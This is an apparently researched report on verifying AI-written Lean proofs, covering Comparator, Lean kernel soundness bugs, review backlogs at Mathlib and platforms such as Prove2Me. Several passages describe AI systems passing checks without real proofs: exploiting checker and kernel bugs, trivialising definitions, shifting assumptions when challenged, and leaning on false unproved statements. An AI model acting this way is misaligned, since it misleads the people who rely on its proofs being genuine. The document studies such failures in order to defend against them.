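The tool lean4checker catches theorems that entered Lean's records without being checked by the kernel. During a build, Lean saves all definitions, theorems and proofs in compiled files. lean4checker reads these files and sends their contents through the kernel again. The Lean manual recommends running it in continuous integration, both to catch bugs in Lean's record-keeping and to deter simple attacks.

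Replay tests only what is in the files. In May 2025, Jason Rute wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have found a bug that the editor, the build and lean4checker all missed. Lean printed no warning about `sorry` and never added the theorem to its records, so lean4checker had no theorem to check. There is no sign that anyone at DeepSeek planned this. Rute thought careful human review was the best safeguard.

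A few days later, Rute wrote that a secure tool would need to compare a submitted theorem with a reference statement and trace the theorem's axioms, without being fooled by any tactic or other code from the author. He did not mind if the tool occasionally rejected a valid proof that it couldn't handle, as long as it never accepted an invalid one.

Such a tool also has to protect the computer it runs on. A determined attacker's code could corrupt the files that lean4checker reads or take over the whole machine, and then no check run on that machine could be trusted. So the build has to run in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, and the checks have to run outside it.

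### Writing the statement first

Comparator, a tool that the Lean manual calls the gold standard, combines these precautions. The manual recommends it for high-risk settings such as proof competitions with large rewards. The organiser first writes a reference file, which contains the theorem but no proof. For the multiple-of-6 theorem from the start of this report, `Challenge.lean` would look like this:

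```lean
import Mathlib

theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry
```

The contributor submits `Solution.lean`, which states and proves the same theorem. Here the two lemmas are in another file, `SixLemmas.lean`, which could be thousands of lines long in a real project.

```lean
import SixLemmas

theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_divides n
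  have h3 := three_divides n
  omega
```

A short configuration file, in the format shown in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, connects the two and lists the permitted axioms:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["six_divides"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the result in a simple format. Outside the sandbox, it validates the exported data, compares the two statements, checks the axioms and replays the proof through the kernel. If the contributor had proved divisibility by 3 under the name `six_divides`, the comparison would fail. A theorem that Lean had never recorded, as in the DeepSeek case, would also fail, because there would be nothing to compare. The export contains the fully expanded statement, so redefining a symbol to make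 a different claim look the same on screen would not help.

The organiser still has to trust the sandbox, Comparator itself, the kernel and the reference statement. According to an early version of Comparator's README, nobody had independently tested how well Comparator withstood malicious input.

The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* of the benchmark lean-eval divides the work in the same way. Anyone can propose a problem, and the organisers review it carefully before adding it. Anyone can also submit a solution, which Comparator verifies automatically. According to the instructions on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, contestants write only the files for their own proof and must not edit the reference statement or the file that connects it to their theorem. The organisers prefer problems that need few definitions beyond Mathlib's, perhaps a page.

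SafeVerify is a similar tool that compares two compiled files and accepts only the three standard axioms. According to SafeVerify's page on Reservoir, PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used the tool to verify some of the solutions on its leaderboard.

Reference files are also useful for finished research. A participant in a forum discussion about claimed proofs wanted authors to supply these files because they give everyone a clear target. Without one, readers may have to search a large repository to find out whether the author changed the statement or added an assumption.

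The public registry Palomar requires a reference file and a solution with every formalization, and compares the two itself. Authors also have to describe how they used automation and who reviewed the work. The registry's template on Reservoir fills some of these fields with invalid values so that nobody can leave a plausible default in place by accident.

The PFR project's registered reference file contains six theorems, as *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* explains. They include the versions with exponents 12 and 9, the extension to groups with bounded torsion and the related theorem about whole numbers. Each ends in a deliberate `sorry`, and the repository contains no others. Palomar allows reference files to import only Lean's core library and Mathlib, so readers can understand what the project proved without studying its other files. But the rule excludes results that Mathlib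 cannot yet express, such as the project's entropy versions of the conjecture.

### Faults in the kernel

Comparator's default setup is not enough if the official kernel accepts an invalid proof. The defence is to run the same proof through another kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel. This kernel, lean4lean, runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one, which is written in C++, but it can check all of Mathlib. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, people can prove theorems about it, and Carneiro proved parts of it correct. Chris Bailey wrote another kernel, nanoda, in Rust, and Comparator's README on Reservoir describes how to add it as an optional second check.

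In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that allowed a malicious program to make Lean's kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the notes for the release that fixed the bug. Comparator was not affected because it runs the final check separately.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the problem was a bug in Lean.

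According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel did not check some of the arguments in the definitions of certain recursive data types, so an invalid expression could go there unnoticed. Lean's normal input commands catch such an expression, so an ordinary proof could not trigger the bug by accident. An author had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. But the invalid definition was still present after the export, so Comparator's final check accepted it too.

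Nanoda did examine those arguments, but a week-old version also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was already fixed in the current version. The disproof exploited both bugs by using an expression that the official kernel skipped and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of the Equational Theories Project's maintainers, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

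A second kernel therefore made the attack harder, since an attacker needed two different bugs. But the protection depended on using an up-to-date version and on how independent the two kernels were. Carneiro had adapted lean4lean's treatment of these data types from the official kernel, so lean4lean had the same bug.

The developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. The developers then looked for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to make checking more reliable, including the two July fixes. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, which could have let a false theorem through, and two of those bugs affected Comparator when it used only the official kernel.

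Version 4.33.0 contained another bug, which the developers have since fixed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves it as a public test on a site that runs many checkers on the same files. Replaying the proof through an affected kernel did not expose the bug, because the kernel made the same error again, but nanoda and the current lean4lean both reject the file.

The known attacks on the Lean kernel required carefully constructed input that a person would be unlikely to write by mistake, so the many repairs made within a few weeks give little reason to distrust Lean proofs in general. Anyone can also recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel, which is much easier than asking referees to reread old papers. The risk is greater for a submission from an AI system that has made many attempts, especially now that such systems can help find kernel bugs. For these submissions, checking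 with the official kernel alone is no longer enough, and also running a current independent kernel adds little work.

### Shortcuts in definitions

A reference statement offers less protection when contributors have to write some of the definitions. Suppose a contributor must define "sorted list" and prove that a program always produces one. If every list satisfies the definition, the proof is trivial, and neither the kernel nor an axiom audit will find anything wrong.

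Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues of a swarm of AI research agents. In that study, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. An honest author can make a similar mistake. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a formalization in the theory of gases where human reviewers noticed that the class of test functions used in a theorem, as defined, contained only the zero function, which made the theorem trivially true.

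Gusev and Bernal Neira think that people or AI agents could compare the definitions with the intended mathematics. They suggest rechecking a random sample of these judgements to measure how often people and agents are each wrong. How much the checkers must read depends on how many definitions can affect the result.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that automatically finds the parts of a project that people need to check. It starts from a theorem that people care about and follows its dependencies through the project. For each theorem it reaches, it follows only the dependencies in the statement, since the kernel has already checked the proof. It follows every dependency of a definition, because any part of a definition can change what a statement means. It also includes all of the project's axioms.

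For the multiple-of-6 theorem, the tool would drop both lemmas because they appear only in the proof. The statement uses only Mathlib definitions, so the theorem would be the only item left to read. If the organiser had written a new definition of "divides", that definition would stay on the list, along with any other project definitions it used.

Yanahama and Sannai tested the method on six Lean projects. For each selected theorem, they counted the project's definitions and theorems that it depended on, directly or indirectly, and then how many remained after pruning.

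| Project | Theorems tested | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | over 99% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 9 | 96.2% |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 94.4% |
| PhysLib, a physics library | 5 | 69.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Imperial College) | 6 | 59.8% |
| XMSS, a digital signature scheme | 5 | 27.3% |

The classical form of Carleson's theorem depended on 1,963 items, of which five remained. The method saves the most when a project consists mainly of long proofs about concepts that Mathlib already defines, and much less when the project has to build new ones. In the Fermat project, for example, the step that applies Mazur's theorem to the Frey curve depended on 23 items, of which 16 remained.

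These figures measure how much material the tool removes, not how much time it saves. Yanahama and Sannai call the number of items a proxy for the amount of material to review, and did not time any reviewers. The method also relies on Mathlib's definitions being correct, and it cannot evaluate the items it leaves. Some of those items may take an expert a long time to review. For example, the rule for when two finite adeles are close would count as a single definition, but a reviewer would have to know why the more obvious rule is wrong.

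## AI-written contributions and the shortage of reviewers, 2025–2026

Mathlib's reviewers judge the definitions and statements that people submit, and they also read the proofs, although Lean's kernel has already accepted them. In the PFR project, volunteers proved lemmas faster than Tao could write up new ones. By 2026, Mathlib's contributors and their AI tools were producing finished proofs faster than reviewers could read them.

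In September 2025, Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. A year later it had around 3,000, of which more than 600 were active in the review queue, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A pull request can be open but outside the queue, for example because it conflicts with newer code or depends on an unmerged pull request.

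In *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang counts 650 contributors and 53 reviewers. Anyone may comment on a pull request, but only the 26 reviewers who are also maintainers can accept one. If these numbers still hold, there are about 23 queued pull requests for each maintainer. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a roadmap in which the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, names the review queue as the main limit on Mathlib's growth. The roadmap puts the backlog at roughly 300 pull requests and the median wait at around two weeks. The Next Web may have counted the backlog differently, so the two figures don't prove that the queue has doubled.

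Tan blames a surge of submissions from people who use AI to formalize theorems, some of whom don't know Mathlib's requirements. There seem to be no published figures on how much of the growth comes from AI.

Xie and colleagues tested whether AI systems could help with the reviewing and found that they were poor at it. They collected 15,895 versions of past Mathlib pull requests, all of which compiled. Mathlib had accepted some, and contributors had revised or abandoned the rest. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, judged 500 versions of each kind. It correctly classified 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. The test may be somewhat unfair, since a version that needed one small change counted as not ready, and newer models may do better. According to The Next Web, Buzzard says that Mathlib does not currently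 accept AI reviews.

### Why Mathlib refuses correct proofs

A proof in Mathlib has to be useful to people working on something else. If a lemma is true but too narrow, the next person will have to prove a slightly different version. Tan gives an example from a repository that Tom Adamczewski published in September 2026, written mainly by GPT-6 Astra. The repository disproves Ramaekers's conjecture, which concerns lists of whole numbers that add up to zero, for lists of four numbers. Its central definition, the "quality" of a set of lists, applied only to the lists in that problem. Tan's own definition applies to any set of lists of any fixed length. Tan adapted the AI-written proof to use this definition and confirmed the result.

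The same repository included a named definition of the function that returns its input unchanged. The kernel accepts this, but anyone who uses the function has to expand the definition before a tactic such as `ring` can work with it.

Reviewers also ask for additions that no proof needs. When Tan submitted lemmas about coprime whole numbers, Mathlib's maintainers asked for matching lemmas about a closely related concept. Such requests are common. In Xie and colleagues' collection, 3,687 of the accepted pull requests had an earlier version that compiled but was changed before Mathlib accepted it.

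Long or repetitive proofs also take more work to maintain, because whoever changes a definition has to repair everything that depends on it. Joseph Myers, a participant in a forum discussion about AI-written libraries, suspected that the excess length multiplies across the levels of a theory. If an AI system writes ten times as much code as necessary at each level, a result that rests on three levels would need 1,000 times as much code as it should.

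These standards matter less for a project that ends once its main theorem is proved. Mathlib has no such end point, and it cannot accept code like the 13 million lines of Anthropic's AI-written Fermat proof without changes.

### Mathlib's rules on AI-written code

In September 2025, Michael Rothgang of the University of Bonn suggested that contributors disclose their use of AI. He explained in *policy proposal* (Rothgang, 2025) that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so he would look for different things when reviewing their code. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought disclosure was irrelevant. He argued that reviewers don't ask whether an author had help from a friend and should judge only the quality of the work. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer, replied that authors should acknowledge a friend's help too, and that knowing about AI use changes what feedback is worth giving. Niels Voss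 warned that if reviewers held AI use against a pull request, people would hide it.

Rothgang drafted an AI policy in December, and the Lean community's contribution page now includes one. It allows AI use, but contributors must name the tools they used and explain how they used them. They must also be able to vouch for all the code they submit and understand everything the AI wrote. The page says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of Mathlib's standards, and that fixing it requires people who can write Lean by hand. It adds that when contributors don't want to learn this, maintainers spend more effort on a contribution than it is worth.

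No program can enforce either rule. The kernel lets Mathlib accept a proof without knowing anything about its author, but Mathlib again has to rely on the author's honesty and competence for everything the kernel doesn't check. Voss's warning also applies to the published policy, which describes AI-written code unfavorably and so gives people a reason to keep quiet about using AI. A reviewer can ask questions to check whether an author understands the code, but an AI system may write the answers too. Snir Broshi complained in December 2025 that a reviewer might be chatting with a language model without knowing it.

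### Sphere packing and Gauss

The sphere packing problem asks how densely equal balls can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in eight dimensions places the balls at the points of a regular grid called the E₈ lattice, where they fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Her proof builds on work by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, who had shown that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density of every packing. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function whose limit is exactly the density of the E₈ packing, so no other packing can be denser.

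In March 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, began formalizing this proof. With several colleagues, they wrote a blueprint and stated the main theorem in Lean, and in July 2025 they opened the project to the public. Avigad (2026) describes the involvement of AI companies in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. Several approached the team that autumn, looking for problems to test their products on. The team welcomed AI-written pull requests and revised them to meet its standards. One company, Math Inc., contributed in November, then stopped communicating and worked on the rest of the proof in secret.

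Math Inc.'s autoformalization model, Gauss, finished the eight-dimensional proof in February 2026. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took five days and increased the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Gauss formalized one piece that the team had not yet completed, which concerned the two functions that make up the magic function. The Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, leaves one of them unchanged and reverses the sign of the other. Proving this requires moving the path of an integral that touches a line where the function being integrated is undefined.

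Gauss worked from the human-written blueprint and Lean code. The team had already written the definitions and the main theorem, so nobody had to check whether an AI system had stated the problem correctly.

The code was much harder to reuse. Gauss introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, and often repeated an argument instead of turning it into a lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines. It also proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib and facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. A later clean-up reduced the code to 60,000 lines, which Hariharan and colleagues found harder than generating the proof.

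Gauss then formalized the corresponding result in 24 dimensions. AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks and more than 200,000 lines. Avigad adds that Math Inc. did it without further input from the team.

AIhub presents the whole effort as a collaboration in which Gauss helped with some intermediate steps. This describes the code fairly, since the eight-dimensional proof depended on both the team and Gauss, but it omits that the team had not agreed to the takeover. Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided mathematics, recalls that Hariharan looked pale when he brought him the news. Avigad quotes Matthew Ballard, who called what the company had done "drive-by proving".

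The team worried about credit, because Gauss's success depended on almost two years of work, mostly by people early in their careers. They worried even more that Math Inc. would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof nearly worthless on its own. The participants had wanted to understand her argument better and to build a library for later work. A publicised success could have removed the incentive to tidy the code.

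Math Inc. then worked with the team on sharing credit in its announcements and promised to help improve the code in the open. In March, Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic. The April paper by Hariharan and colleagues, which has a co-author from Math Inc., is milder than Avigad's essay, but it also says that the company's direct route to the theorem did not fully serve the project's aims.

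Gauss's five-day run changed the team's tasks more than it eliminated them, and left months of reading and rewriting. In April the team was still comparing Gauss's proof with the blueprint and thought it might replace parts of the proof. It planned to write its own proofs of two inequalities near the end of the argument, following a proof by Seewoo Lee, and to generalize the argument about moving the path of an integral so that it covers more general paths. The team also had to bring Gauss's code up to Mathlib's standards.

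### Should AI have a library with lower standards?

On 4 February 2026, Buzzard asked on the Lean community's chat forum what would go wrong if AI systems extended and maintained a badly written copy of Mathlib. In *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026), he said he was not proposing this but realised he had no coherent argument against it. AI systems were solving some of Erdős's problems in Lean. They could not attempt problems in the Langlands programme because nobody could yet state those problems in Lean, and Mathlib was growing too slowly to change this soon.

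Andrew Yang, Buzzard's PhD student, asked what an unreadable proof of a known theorem was worth. Buzzard answered that it was a step towards AI proofs of new theorems that people could not prove themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a library exists for people to learn from and build on, or to supply AI systems with definitions and lemmas. In the first case, an unreadable proof contributes little; in the second, readability matters only as far as it affects those systems.

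Some participants argued that poor code would eventually stop the AI systems too. Anatole Dedecker doubted that they could prove much without Mathlib's carefully designed definitions, and expected them to struggle when they had to build on definitions of their own. Srinivas reported a failed attempt to formalize a famous theorem about distributed computing with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model handled the definitions well but then added unreasonably strong assumptions to important lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Buzzard asked how Srinivas knew that the solution wasn't to pay for a better AI.

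The AI-written Fermat proof has since weakened Dedecker's argument, because it develops a large body of number theory that Mathlib lacks. But it supports Anne Baanen's objection about the computing power needed to compile such a library. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

Chris Henson said better models wouldn't necessarily remove the need for people to compare every important definition with the mathematics it was supposed to express. Buzzard thought this would take little time, but Henson, who mostly reviews computer science, said it took considerable effort whenever AI had been involved. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the sphere packing team, worried that if a theorem was already in the low-quality library, people might not bother to write a good version for Mathlib, and those who did might get no recognition.

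Tan makes the most forceful case for strict standards, arguing that many AI-assisted projects are concerned only with whether the target theorem is true and produce code that nobody can read or build on. He also criticises lean-eval for letting contestants hide their code, because this encourages them to treat the existence of a proof as the whole achievement. Myers suggested using AI for the more mechanical parts of Mathlib's reviews while leaving the standards unchanged.

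In late 2025, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had drafted rules for a permissive library called "merely true" but had not launched it. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reproduces the draft. Scripts would merge any pull request that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms, without human review. After each Lean update, maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and leave AI systems to restore them. Contributors could rewrite or delete each other's work, so the draft admitted only accounts linked to an identifiable person or organisation.

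### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is also a separate library for AI-written mathematics, but it has a plan and a review process. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, is setting it up with the Mathlib Initiative. It is meant to cover as much established mathematics as possible in a form that other projects can reuse.

According to Tau Ceti's README, people write the roadmaps, which describe what to formalize, and other people review every change to them. AI systems write all the Lean code, and people may report problems with it but leave the repairs to AI. People also remain responsible for the build scripts and other infrastructure.

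A pull request must pass automatic tests, including limits of 3,000 added lines and 1,250 lines for a new file. AI reviewers then assess it using published instructions written by people, and approve it, ask for changes or block it. They must look for definitions that don't express the intended mathematics, statements that are true for trivial reasons, and difficulties that have been moved elsewhere rather than resolved, as happened with Srinivas's model. Scripts audit the code's axioms before it enters the library.

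The organisers try to avoid another takeover like the one in sphere packing. People can register what they intend to work on, and Tau Ceti will leave recent research results to anyone with a credible plan to formalize them, but it will not wait for others to formalize standard graduate-level material. Student projects have priority, and the organisers say they will delete material from the library if it uses a student's partly published work.

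Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but does not submit its code to Mathlib, so it adds nothing to Mathlib's review queue. Mathlib's contributors can take material from Tau Ceti and rewrite it themselves. Tau Ceti's contributors pay for the AI systems that write their code, and the organisers acknowledge that this may exclude people without funding.

The project already publishes documentation and tagged versions that other projects can build on. This infrastructure seems to be its main achievement so far, and the quality of the AI reviews remains uncertain. Xie and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their agents approved most of the code that was not ready. Tau Ceti's reviewers, however, have more specific instructions and may use better models. The organisers have built prototypes for comparing reviews, with both people and AI systems as judges, but do not seem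 to have published results.

### Tao's network for explicit analytic number theory

Tao chose a subject in which he thought lower standards would do little harm. Many theorems about prime numbers establish only that an error is small for sufficiently large numbers. In explicit analytic number theory, mathematicians work out how small the error is and how large the numbers must be. For example, let θ(x) be the sum of the logarithms of all primes up to x. By a 2022 result, θ(x) differs from x by at most 0.00006% once x is larger than about 10 trillion. Papers in this field take such constants from earlier papers, so a mistake in one can spread, and an improvement to one can take years to reach all the results that depend on it.

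In 2025 Tao started a network to formalize many of these papers together in Lean. His slides (Tao, 2026, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*) describe the aim as a "living spreadsheet" in which people can change one constant and have AI tools update the rest within hours or days. He considered the field suited to heavy AI use because the calculations are tedious, many of the intermediate results are of no interest for Mathlib, and the work is unlikely to compete with human-led projects.

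Tao distinguishes four levels of quality.

| Level | Priority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Reusable, maintainable and general | Mathlib |
| Publication | Carefully organised for particular applications | The prime number theorem project that hosts the network |
| Prototype | Fast development, with some parts moving to a higher level later | Tao's network |
| Bare proof | Only that the theorem is true | Code with no required structure |

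The network therefore accepts loosely organised code that Mathlib would refuse, and contributors can improve the best parts later. By May 2026 the network had dozens of contributors, and Chebyshev's theorems, which estimate how many primes there are up to a given number, had already moved from there to Mathlib.

Another result concerns highly abundant numbers, whose divisors have a larger sum than those of any smaller number. The least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n is highly abundant exactly when n is at most 70, or from 81 to 96, 125 to 148 or 169 to 172. The Lean proof depends on a published estimate that nobody in the network had yet formalized. Three of Tao's students are also developing AI pipelines that adapt existing proofs to new constants. These pipelines work to some extent, but each run takes several hours. They work best when the constants change only slightly.

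The contributors found a few errors in the literature, most of them minor. Many published tables were wrong in the last digit because of rounding. The network now loosens each published bound slightly, for instance by 1%, so that a rounding error doesn't invalidate the results that depend on the bound.

False statements are a particular danger here because the network includes many published results with `sorry` in place of a proof. If one of these results is false as written in Lean, it can be used to prove anything, and Tao reports that AI tools often used false statements this way. An axiom listing would show that such a proof depends on `sorryAx`, but so do many of the network's legitimate proofs, and the listing doesn't show whether the unproved results are true.

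People usually noticed the problem immediately because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases, they noticed it only when AI tools proved later, difficult theorems just as easily. The tools were also good at finding simple counterexamples to false statements. Contributors used them to search the whole repository for such errors, with reasonable success, but Tao says these searches were far from comprehensive.

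## An AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026, and the platform behind it

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which its AI model Claude had written in eleven days in August. Dozens of Claude agents, each working on part of the proof, coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform for shared formalization projects. Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University developed the platform with colleagues elsewhere. Like Tao's network, Prove2Me lets contributors build on statements that nobody has proved yet. Anyone with an AI agent can contribute, so the platform also has to limit the damage from false or useless statements without having people read them all.

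### One card per statement

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prove2Me* that an ordinary shared repository does not suit large numbers of agents. When someone changes a file, Lean must recompile every file that depends on it. Agents who edit the same files get in each other's way, and their pull requests must wait for a maintainer or coordinating agent to merge them. Prove2Me avoids these problems by storing each theorem separately from its proofs.

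Every theorem has a card with a description in ordinary language, a list of imports and the formal statement, which ends in `sorry`. The platform compiles the card to check that the statement is valid Lean. After that, nobody can change it. Each card is tied to a specific version of Lean and Mathlib.

To prove the theorem, a contributor submits a file with a theorem named `solution`. Its statement must match the card exactly, and its proof may not contain `sorry` or add axioms. But the file may import other cards, including ones that are still open. Chen and colleagues call such a file a proof-sketch. For the multiple-of-6 theorem, it would look like this:

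```lean
import Mathlib
import Theorems.Thm_two_divides
import Theorems.Thm_three_divides

theorem solution (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_divides n
  have h3 := three_divides n
  omega
```

The platform compiles this file using the statements of the two lemmas, which are the theorem's children, without needing their proofs. Once contributors prove both children, the platform automatically marks the theorem as proved. An agent can split a difficult child into smaller cards in the same way, and contributors can work on these without downloading or compiling the main theorem.

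On the platform, any agent can create tasks for others, and results don't need to be merged. The PFR project needed an organiser to write the tasks and merge the results.

Agents can search the platform using the cards' descriptions, and are supposed to do so before they add a statement. They can import any proved theorem, even from an unrelated project. Contributors earn credit for proving an open theorem and for stating a theorem that other people's proofs later import.

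### False and useless statements

The platform calls each project a mission, and people review only a small part of it: the main theorem, the definitions it depends on, and the milestones, which are the most important lemmas in the source. The person who proposes the mission, called its captain, has an AI agent draft these in Lean and must then confirm each statement individually. A moderator reviews the mission before it opens.

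Captains don't need to know Lean. A second agent, which sees the Lean code but not the source, translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the captain compares the translation with the original. In an example about one of Erdős's problems, the translation showed that the Lean statement included the case n = 0 and allowed empty sets. This method depends on an accurate translation and an attentive captain, since the platform can record the captain's click but not whether the captain understood the statement. Chen and colleagues still consider human review necessary, and cite a recent audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements expressed the intended claim.

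Nobody has to review the other cards, because a false lemma cannot make the main theorem appear proved. Nobody can prove the lemma, so any theorem that relies on it stays open. A false lemma can still waste a lot of work, so Prove2Me also accepts disproofs of a card's statement.

One mission formalized Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture, which derives the conjecture from a theorem about high-dimensional cubes. An agent based part of the argument on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version that added the missing boundary condition, and this version completed that part of the proof. In Tao's network, a result that relies on a false statement could look finished, but Prove2Me still shows it as open.

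The platform has weaker defences against statements that are true but useless. Users can vote cards up or down. A statement that nobody imports earns no credit for reuse, but it still takes up space and clutters search results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open submission will attract poor and malicious contributions, and suggest a reputation system as one possible solution.

### Who takes part, and what they have finished

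A contributor needs an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, which rules out ordinary web chatbots. The contributor tells the agent to fetch the platform's instructions. The agent then registers, sets up its workspace and asks whether to solve missions or publish them. The contributor does not need to know Lean or the mathematics. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, counted 186 missions on 9 September.

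Chen and colleagues describe four missions that contributors completed between mid-June and the end of July.

| Source | Lines of Lean | Agents | Subscriptions | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper on filling in missing matrix entries | 81,000 | 9 | $600 | 16 |
| A theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | $400 | 8 |
| A textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | $400 | 13 |
| A textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | $200 | 7 |

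Chen and colleagues compare Prove2Me with a $100,000 textbook formalization, apparently the one Buzzard mentioned in April. It used 30,000 agents and produced 130,000 lines, fewer than the largest Prove2Me mission. They warn that this was not a controlled experiment, because the mathematics differed, the Prove2Me missions used newer models, and flat-rate subscriptions cannot be compared directly with metered use. They cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the platform and how much from the models.

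The table also shows little about strangers working together. The costs are based on one $200 subscription per person, so no mission involved more than three people. Anthropic reports that some of its researchers later used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days, working together entirely through Prove2Me. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. These results are good evidence that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can formalize substantial mathematics. Chen and colleagues list only completed missions, so they do not show how often missions fail.

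### Eleven days in August

Peng, who also works at Anthropic, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng's team then switched to Prove2Me and a new harness (the software that runs the agents and gives them instructions).

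According to Anthropic's account, both the harness and the coordination platform changed between the failed attempts and the successful run. The successful run could also use code from the failed attempts, and that code makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated boilerplate. The account therefore doesn't support The Next Web's conclusion that the platform was the only difference between failure and success.

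The successful run began in the early hours of 7 August. By the sixth day, the agents had proved more than 10,000 theorems. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, US Eastern time, an agent proved the last open card. Within seconds, the platform marked all the remaining theorems that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

According to Anthropic, the final proof contains 29,511 theorems, each with its own card, plus about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It has about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without the boilerplate. The agents generated roughly six billion tokens (words or parts of words). They ran on an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, one of its public models.

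The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of the original proof, rather than the modern route that Taylor and Buzzard had planned. Both begin with the Frey curve and Mazur's work. The 1995 account then uses a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell about the prime 3 as the starting point for showing that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a kind that does not exist.

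The agents proved all these theorems, including Mazur's, which Buzzard had planned to assume, but only in the special cases that the argument needs.

### What people contributed

People wrote the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says in its timeline of the run that people wrote no other Lean and no mathematics, although they sometimes commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. One of Peng's instructions was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, so the run did not depend on the human-reviewed milestones that Prove2Me normally uses.

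The agents also built on a lot of earlier human work. They used Mathlib and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and an older formalization of a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their first step, which reduces the theorem to a claim about Frey curves, follows Imperial's blueprint.

The agents often misjudged how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. They finished it that night. On the tenth day, an agent completed a step in just over two hours that the agents had expected to take weeks. It wrote a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try, and explained that a proof from a few days earlier already contained most of the difficult part.

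### Agents reviewing each other's statements

Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true as written. These reviewers tested special cases, compared the statement with what they remembered of the literature and looked for missing assumptions. On the ninth day, they found a false statement and corrected it. Less than three hours later, the agents had proved everything in that branch of the argument.

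The reviewers also made mistakes. On the morning of the last day, one Claude agent reported that it had approved a false lemma, which nobody had started to prove yet. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

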